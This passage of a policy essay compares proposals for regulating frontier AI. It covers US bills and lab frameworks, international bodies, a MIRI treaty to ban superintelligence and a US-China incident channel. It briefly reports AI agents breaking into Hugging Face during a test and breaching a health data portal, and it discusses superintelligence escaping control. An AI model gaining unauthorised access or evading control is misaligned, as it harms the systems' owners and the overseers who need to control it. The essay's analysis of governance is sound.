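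Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover only models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). The compute threshold is a tenth of the example that Anderljung and colleagues gave in 2023, so small developers would be exempt mainly because of their revenue and spending. Civil penalties would rise with repeated violations and depend on global annual revenue, so *F* in the game would be higher for larger labs.

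On 30 November Amodei extended the proposal to cover what companies do internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the additions, which include risk assessments before training or internal use, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of only 14 days. The shorter wait fits the game, in which a company will accept some delay alone, but less than it would if its rivals had to wait too. Anthropic did accept a longer delay when it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

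### ARI's framework and the call for audits

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government a larger role. It covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a safety framework covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Some states already require published frameworks, but the plan would add a federal regulator to decide what an adequate framework must contain. Labs could advise on those requirements but would not write them.

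Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers might later take over much of the compliance checking, if enough competent ones appear, but the government would always judge the frameworks themselves. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from any one developer. These payment rules partly address the worry of Nguyen and colleagues about labs that pay their own evaluators.

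ARI is also more specific than Amodei about stopping a lab. Every framework would have to state the conditions under which the developer must halt. In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt to development, internal use or release. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to do so.

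Limits like these matter because the US government already intervenes without them. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". TechCentral reports that Anthropic negotiated for two weeks to restore access to its newest models after the June shutdown, and said the process had no rules, protocol or playbook. A statute could therefore make regulation more predictable for the labs as well as stricter. The export-control powers behind the shutdown would remain unless Congress also changed them.

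One argument for compulsory audits before release is that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep even their own safety commitments. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, made this argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They wrote that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and they asked for independent audits before a model is deployed, whether internally or externally. An audit raises *q*. It also happens before release, whereas a fine after an open-weight release cannot retrieve the copies. But a lab could fail its audit and release the model anyway unless someone has the authority to act on the result.

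The Brookings reply to the companies' offer at the G7 summit proposes standards that go beyond safety testing. The reply, co-written by Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, suggests that companies might have to let other developers connect to their systems and obtain computing power. It warns that a process confined to technical matters would give companies "the appearance of accountability but without substance". The proposal is international, but it also supports the case for national law, because an AI standard, like the Basel rules, would probably need national regulators to enforce it. The United States has no regulator with that power over frontier models.

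| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | The same body, with federal agencies | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market |
| Amodei | Left open in the essay | A government agency or authorised private testers | The government, for four risks |
| ARI | Federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Senior officials in an emergency, then a court |
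| Brookings | Companies, governments and civil society together | Auditors of company conduct, not named | No specific power, though the standards must be enforceable |

The proposals differ most clearly in the last column. Amodei's and Hassabis's plans could lead to similar tests, and even similar testers, but under Hassabis's plan a lab could ignore a bad result until the mandatory stage begins.

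### Immature tests and foreign rivals

Amodei supplies some of the best evidence for the objection that a law would lock in bad tests. Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy, and he says that when such a policy fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A company can revise its policy much more easily than Congress can amend a law. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its framework that the discipline of evaluating AI is "young".

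ARI would keep the tests out of the statute. Congress would set the five kinds of risk in law, and the regulator would revise the standards and the compute threshold at regular intervals. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

That answers most of the objection, but not all of it. ARI's plan forbids standards that protect the public less than those of the previous cycle. The regulator could replace an outdated test, but would first have to show that the new one protects the public at least as well, which is difficult when the science is unsettled. ARI also suggests that when a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work should stop until they resolve it. Such disagreements could be common while tests are immature. A law that began with compulsory testing, incident reports and a narrow emergency power would avoid much of this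 difficulty while still giving rival labs the same basic duties.

The objection about foreign development combines two claims. The first, that strict rules would drive American labs abroad, is fairly weak if the rules apply to anyone selling in the United States, as Hassabis proposes. The second, that foreign labs would catch up while American labs waited for test results, is more serious. According to InfoCom, President Trump has cited the risk of China closing the gap as a reason for lighter rules. Restricting access to the American market gives the United States little leverage over a Chinese lab that sells elsewhere or releases its model weights for free.

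Amodei proposes widening the American lead so that labs can give up some of it to work on safety. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese developers from using data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation. These measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to examine them closely but does not make them wrong.

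A larger difficulty is that the government they depend on has been loosening its controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main chip involved. If chips get through the controls, careful American labs will lose ground, and the pressure to relax domestic rules will grow.

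### A federal statute after the midterms

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over four Republicans. Trump remains president until January 2029, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* notes that his administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate.

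Public opinion favours regulation, but the poll and ballot results are weak evidence of support for testing frontier models. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have been thinking more about data centres than about AI models.

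The main bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original version would also bar states from adding their own obligations in these areas. Since the election, Trahan has been reworking the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

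House Republicans lose their majority on 3 January and hope by then to pass a summer AI bill that Obernolte co-wrote, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Their record makes this doubtful. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

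A second bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The smaller fine is more than the daily revenue of an operator at the $500 million minimum, which is about $1.4 million. But an operator with $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day and might treat the fine as a business expense, a problem that Anthropic's revenue-based penalties address.

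The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. Its sponsors might especially want to close this gap, since they introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

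Democrats do not agree on a replacement. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and independent audits before release. Other Democrats favour a federal charter like those banks hold. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones close to industry practice became law. A federal compromise may well be closer to disclosure and audits than to the blocking power Amodei proposes.

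Comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major incident, according to National Law Review, which expects hearings and narrower measures first. Chip export controls are among the measures most likely to pass. House leaders of both parties support adding them to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Congress may therefore enact the part of Amodei's programme that protects the American lead before the part that would require labs to use that lead for testing.

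## The case for an international body or a treaty now

An American law, even one with every power Amodei wants, would not bind a lab that neither operates nor sells in the United States. This limit is the starting point for people who want an international body or a treaty now. Some want a UN agency that would set standards and help check compliance. Others want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, before anyone builds it.

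### Harm that crosses borders

The main argument for an international body or treaty now is that AI creates externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) points out that someone could use a model built in one country to make a chemical weapon or attack infrastructure in another. The effects of accidents with powerful systems could also cross borders. A government deciding how strictly to regulate its labs has little reason to count harm to foreigners, so it will tend to regulate too little.

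Some simple algebra gives an idea of how large this gap can be. Suppose a precaution costs a country *c* and lowers the probability of a global disaster by Δ*p*. The disaster would do harm *H* to the whole world, and a share *s* of it would fall on that country. The world gains from the precaution if Δ*p* × *H* > *c*, but the country itself gains only if

$$s \, \Delta p \, H > c$$

A country that would suffer 5% of the harm therefore has a selfish reason to take a precaution only if the precaution's benefit to the world is more than 20 times its cost. If twenty such countries agree to act together, each pays *c* once and benefits from all twenty reductions in risk. Each country then gains whenever Δ*p* × *H* > *c*, which is also the condition for a precaution to benefit the world as a whole.

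One lax country can also undo the caution of the others. If four countries have labs capable of causing a global disaster, and each country has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If three of them then cut their own risk to 0.1%, but the fourth hurries to overtake them and lets its risk rise to 5%, the total rises to 1 − 0.999³ × 0.95, or 5.3%. *International Governance*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues that strict rules in one country are not enough because no country has a monopoly on developing AI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe unless they cooperate with others.

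Most countries have no frontier lab to regulate. Moldova and Kenya, like other countries, would be exposed to an AI-enabled cyberattack or pandemic, but they have no vote in Congress or seat on Hassabis's standards body. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai in July that AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

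This argument applies only to harm that crosses borders. A country's own law can deal with a biased hiring system used only there. The argument is also weaker for the worst disasters. If a model might kill everyone, even a small country's share of the harm is enormous, so a purely selfish government would have enough reason to take precautions. A government that still does nothing probably either doubts the danger or fears that a rival will go ahead anyway. A treaty can help with the fear of rivals, but it does little to persuade a government that doubts the danger.

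### Four possible institutions

Anderljung and colleagues gave almost no design for the international stage. Five of them were also among the eleven people who wrote Ho and colleagues' paper, which sketches four institutions that could serve at that stage, separately or together.

| Institution | What it would do | Precedents | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts together to agree on the risks, the opportunities and what to do about them | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to draw on; political pressure on the experts |
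| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Financial Action Task Force, IAEA | Slow standard-setting; states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or build advanced AI and give underserved countries access | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | May spread dangerous abilities; access alone may not help poor countries much |
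| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the compute and model access to work on safety | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER | Labs may refuse access; may draw safety researchers away from labs |

A version of the commission now exists in the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. The panel has less research to draw on than the IPCC did. Ho and colleagues noted that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, using 14,000 papers, and that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce by comparison.

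The governance organization is the closest of the four to stage three. It could monitor countries through self-reporting, as the Paris climate agreement does. It could check that each country has adopted adequate rules, as ICAO does for aviation. Or it could inspect large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. They also worry about speed, because a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available.

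The collaborative could encourage countries to join by offering safe access to advanced AI in return for accepting the rules. Altman's forum would use the same incentive. The collaborative could also use its models defensively, for example to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This defensive use would matter most once many people could train dangerous models. But a model good enough to find those weaknesses could also help someone exploit them, so the collaborative would have to guard the model's weights closely.

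Ho and colleagues are cautious about all four. They say a governance organization "may be valuable" if the risks are global and the technical defences that countries can adopt alone are not enough. That is some support for an international body, but not for creating one immediately.

### What governments have proposed

The most prominent request for an international body is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Another country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc,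 2026).

The countries that did not sign the Call at its launch matter more than those that did, because almost all the leading labs are based in them. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. India, Japan and South Korea did not sign either, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London.

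The signatories ask companies for safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and want evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They address this request to companies, not legislatures, so it is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

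Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the Call describes a more modest body. IAEA inspectors carry out verification themselves, whereas the new institution would "enable" it, and its main response when a model crossed a threshold would be to call a meeting. The Call also leaves the thresholds for governments to negotiate. AlgorithmWatch's complaint that a global agreement would take years has some force here, since the signatories have so far agreed only to explore the idea.

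China has moved faster, but towards a different goal. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more had joined by early August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. SESEC says WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The organization is open to any state and operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026).

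WAICO's three work priorities are to train people and share technology with developing countries, match AI suppliers with users, and support the UN's work on AI. Its founding agreement mentions safety, but the priorities don't include testing models or verifying compliance. Of the institutions Ho and colleagues describe, WAICO resembles the collaborative much more than the governance organization. It also plans to encourage countries to build open-source AI together, which could speed up the proliferation that stage three is supposed to manage. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO and also signed the Call for Control, so some governments evidently see no conflict between wider access and stricter oversight.

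Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in late September that countries should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. This kind of treaty sets out principles and institutions first and leaves detailed obligations for later, as the UN climate convention did. Balakrishnan argued that the UN should play a central role because every country belongs to it. He also suggested work that could start while governments still disagree about rules, such as comparable tests and fast cross-border reporting of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

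The United States and China, meanwhile, agreed at a summit in Washington in September on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Tribune objects that the two governments have not said which incidents would justify using the channel, and that the other 191 UN members have no part in the arrangement. But it includes the two countries that matter most to any treaty, neither of which is part of the Call for Control.

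### A treaty to prohibit superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants something much stronger. Its president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would escape human control and cause human extinction. Later that year Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely. The main terms are:

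- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal but monitored.
- **Chips.** Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips has to be in a declared facility that the parties can monitor.
- **Research.** The parties ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.
- **Existing AI.** People can go on using today's safe applications.

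The training limit that Scher and colleagues propose is a hundredth of the example threshold that Anderljung and colleagues gave in 2023, and a tenth of the one in Anthropic's framework. Models above those two thresholds would be regulated, whereas Scher and colleagues would forbid training any model above their limit.

A rough calculation shows how the limits on training and chips work together. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a single undeclared cluster of this size could therefore train small models but would need years to train a prohibited one.

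The research ban is there because better algorithms would gradually make the training limit useless. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years (ln 100 / ln 3). The ban is also probably the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre.

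People who favour prohibition think a staged path would arrive too late, partly because a superintelligence could do its damage while its developer was still training or testing it, before any pre-release review. The Hugging Face breach was far less serious than a lasting loss of control, but it showed that keeping a model inside the lab does not guarantee safety.

They also object to waiting for evidence. Hassabis would make testing mandatory once it has proved reliable, and Congress may not act until after a major incident. Both approaches assume that people will get a warning while they can still respond. If the first unmistakable sign of danger is a system that nobody can switch off, the later stages of regulation will never happen. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns more mildly that humans will find it increasingly difficult to keep meaningful control in the coming years.

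Finally, delay makes a treaty harder to enforce. As chips spread, there are more places to check for violations, and as algorithms improve, a violation needs less hardware. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their terms would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, but warned that further progress could make them less effective, and there has been another year of progress since.

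The case for the treaty depends on believing that superintelligence could arrive soon and that nobody will know how to control it when it does. People who accept both claims will see the first two stages mainly as a way to gain time. Anyone who doubts either claim has good reason to reject the treaty, which would mean giving up most of the benefits of better models for an unknown number of years.

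Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Balakrishnan, who shares the worry about losing control, told the UN it was "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. The US government also rejects global governance of AI in general. Still, if the US and Chinese governments both came to believe that superintelligence would probably kill their citizens, each would have a selfish reason to stop developing it, provided each could check that the other had stopped too. Supporters of a ban therefore need to persuade these two governments more than they need to design a better institution.

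### How far the IAEA comparison holds

Altman, Støre and Balakrishnan have all used the IAEA as a model for an international AI body. IAEA inspectors keep track of nuclear material, so the comparison works only if AI has something similar that inspectors could track.

| | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No | Yes, perfectly and almost for free | No |
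| How hard is it to make? | Takes large, specialised plants | Expensive once, then trivial to duplicate | Only a few companies can make the best ones |
| Can inspectors account for it? | Yes, by measuring and weighing it | Hardly, since theft leaves the original in place | Yes, if owners declare where the chips are |
| How much does a dangerous project need? | An amount that physics largely fixes | One copy, and chips to run it on | Less each year, as algorithms improve |

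Missing plutonium shows up as a gap between a facility's records and its stock, but copying a model's weights leaves no such gap because the original stays in place. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. An agency could inspect a lab's security, but it could never be confident that it had found every copy.

Compute is a closer match. Ho and colleagues note that a few countries dominate the supply of chips and cloud computing, and that oversight of data centres might reveal large training runs. But chips have many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, so inspectors would need to know what they were being used for as well as where they were. The amount of compute required also keeps falling. Ho and colleagues cite 2022 estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance drops about tenfold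 every two years. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost $1 million after four years, and inspectors would have to watch many more sites. Inspections designed to catch large training runs could also miss someone running stolen or openly released weights, which takes far less compute than training.

An IAEA for compute would therefore work best while dangerous models are still expensive and few people have them, which supports creating the agency early. But the agency would become less effective just as capable models became widely available, which is the problem stage three is meant to solve.

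The politics also differ. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA carries out most of its inspections, let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI treaty with a similar exemption would leave out the United States and China, where most of the dangerous development takes place. The IAEA also cannot close a plant on its own authority. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

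### Whether partial agreements grow

Supporters of an early start reply that an agreement does not have to be complete on the first day. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before countries started signing the non-proliferation treaty. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to protect the ozone layer without requiring any cuts in the chemicals that damage it. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required cuts, and governments have tightened it several times since.

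Other agreements have stayed weak. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and still have no system for verifying compliance. The ozone agreements had an advantage because industry could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. AI companies have no comparable substitute for more capable models, so the ozone agreements, though faster, are probably the less relevant precedent.

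The diplomacy of autumn 2026 is a small test of whether AI agreements grow. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French president's office published seven weeks after the Call for Control, cites that earlier call as part of the groundwork. Of the six governments BetaKit counted at the launch, all but France had signed the Call for Control. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an early endorser. The larger change was that ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents, and shut systems down when they go wrong. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people can compare models.

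Companies joined and the commitments became more specific, but far fewer governments signed and the pledge still has no legal force. CeSIA said the pledge lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

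Ho and colleagues see a trade-off in starting with a small club of countries that already agree. Such a club can decide quickly, which they think urgent risks may require at first, but countries that had no part in writing the rules may be harder to recruit later. The 37 members of WAICO, which has its headquarters in Shanghai, already have another organization to turn to.

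## The case against an international regulator

The US government has said repeatedly that it will stay out of an international regulator, citing the American lead in AI, economic growth and national sovereignty. Without the country that has most of the leading labs, a regulator would have little to regulate. Some makers of open-weight models object that restricting access makes people less safe, and critics of licensing think a regulator would protect today's biggest companies and give too much power to whoever controls it.

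### The US government's refusal

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the American position at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He accepted international talks on AI but said they must not "drift towards global governance", as Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports. (Kratsios and President Trump now call AI in general "superintelligence" or "SI". They don't mean only the far more capable systems that MIRI wants to ban.)

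He argued in part that the leading country had frontier AI under control. Its government had worked with labs on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate repairs to software vulnerabilities, and clarified which law-enforcement powers apply to harmful uses. He therefore saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. He also argued on democratic grounds that Americans' elected representatives would regulate for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

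Kratsios made the economic argument in New Delhi in February. He said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed export rules that put India in a second tier of partners. He argued that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic for any country, so real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology available, which America would help to provide. The White House's summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), likewise pairs the rejection of global governance with "real AI sovereignty". The position is therefore partly a sales pitch. It also predates the incidents of 2026, since Kratsios had given the Security Council a similar refusal in September 2025, according to the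 Lexington Institute's approving *Kratsios On AI*.

Trump puts more weight on the race with China. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, that the United States was ahead "by a lot", and that he would not stifle the technology's growth. A few days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he put the lead at a year to eighteen months, or two years by some accounts. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

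He repeated the refusal on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports him as saying that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it. He called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He thus objects to international control of AI but accepts that someone has to manage its dangers.

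### What a leader could gain from shared rules

The argument that a leader should not bind itself works well against rules that bind only the leader, but less well against rules that bind everyone. Suppose China is eighteen months behind. If American labs alone pause for three months, the gap shrinks to fifteen months. If both countries' labs pause, the gap stays at eighteen, and the American labs gain three months for safety work. If China agrees to pause but secretly carries on, the gap again shrinks to fifteen. So the argument depends heavily on whether the United States could detect cheating, which Trump does not discuss in his speeches.

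The kind of rule also affects who benefits. Security requirements that make models harder to steal favour the leader, because it has the most to lose. An agreement to keep new countries out would also favour the leader, as the non-proliferation treaty favoured the five nuclear powers. A ceiling on training compute, such as MIRI's, would favour the follower, which could catch up while the leader waited at the ceiling. An American negotiator could reasonably want the security rules but refuse the ceiling. China has reasons to refuse rules that fix it in second place, and would probably ask for something in return for accepting them, such as chips.

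By contrast, the administration has been tightening controls on chips, at least those outside China. On 16 November it announced restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers the protection of sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The United States therefore already takes part in international control of AI when the controls apply to other countries.

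Export controls have an advantage over a treaty because they don't need China's consent. But they can only slow a rival's development, and they don't make the resulting models safer. If Chinese labs catch up, the United States will have less to bargain with than it has now. The leading country therefore has reason to negotiate early, especially if its lead is short.

Refusing to take part also leaves others to write the rules. Xi promoted a world AI organization at the 2025 APEC summit, which Trump skipped, and said it could set governance rules, the Greek news site Liberal.gr reported at the time. That organization, WAICO, now exists. China also wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, alongside its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So far the United States has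 not lost much, because WAICO's priorities do not include testing or verification. China has also given up little by supporting UN governance while Washington blocks the idea.

Kratsios's argument from democracy is harder to answer. Voters can remove a Congress that regulates badly, but not an international agency. The argument would be more persuasive if his administration did not also oppose binding safety rules at home.

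Sovereignty also does not protect a country from harm that starts abroad. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would help America escape a pandemic caused by a bioweapon made abroad with AI's help. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September that no state alone could contain the danger of uncontrolled AI, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose growth Kratsios was defending, urged countries to cooperate on managing the risks.

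How much an international regulator would affect growth depends largely on what it does. Approving every use of AI would be enormously expensive. Requiring a month of testing for the newest models from a dozen companies would cost far less. Kratsios's phrase "centralised control" covers both kinds of regulation.

### The talks with China

The United States accepts talks between governments, but no authority above them. The main example is its arrangement with China. The two countries held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders then agreed at their Washington summit to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

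ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which differ. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and said "in November". Trump claimed that Xi liked the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference over the name is probably harmless, but the same officials will also have to agree on what counts as an incident.

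Reports up to 20 November do not show whether the promised exchange took place. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He gave no results. He cautioned that rivalry for the lead would still continue, as Minh Phương reported in *Trung Quốc - Mỹ tìm kiếm hướng hợp tác trong lĩnh vực AI* (2026).

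Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had read the White House's promise of an exchange as referring to this meeting. If that reading is right, the exchange happened on time but produced very little in public. In its readout, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety and human control of the technology. The Straits Times described the two sides as having agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other of incidents, with its scope and operation still unclear. That is weaker than the September statements, in which both governments had agreed to establish a channel.

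Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results may be close to the limit of what the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

### What an incident channel can do

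Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them, he said, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

Triolo and Kyle Chan of Brookings described the threshold differently. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two governments to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. The table applies both ideas to two real incidents and two invented ones.

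| Incident | Triolo's trigger: unauthorised access in either country | Chan's focus: serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Report | Probably no report |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian health data portal | No report, since it happened in a third country | Probably no report |
| An American lab's agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Report | Report |
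| A lab finds that its unreleased model can help make a bioweapon | No report | No report |

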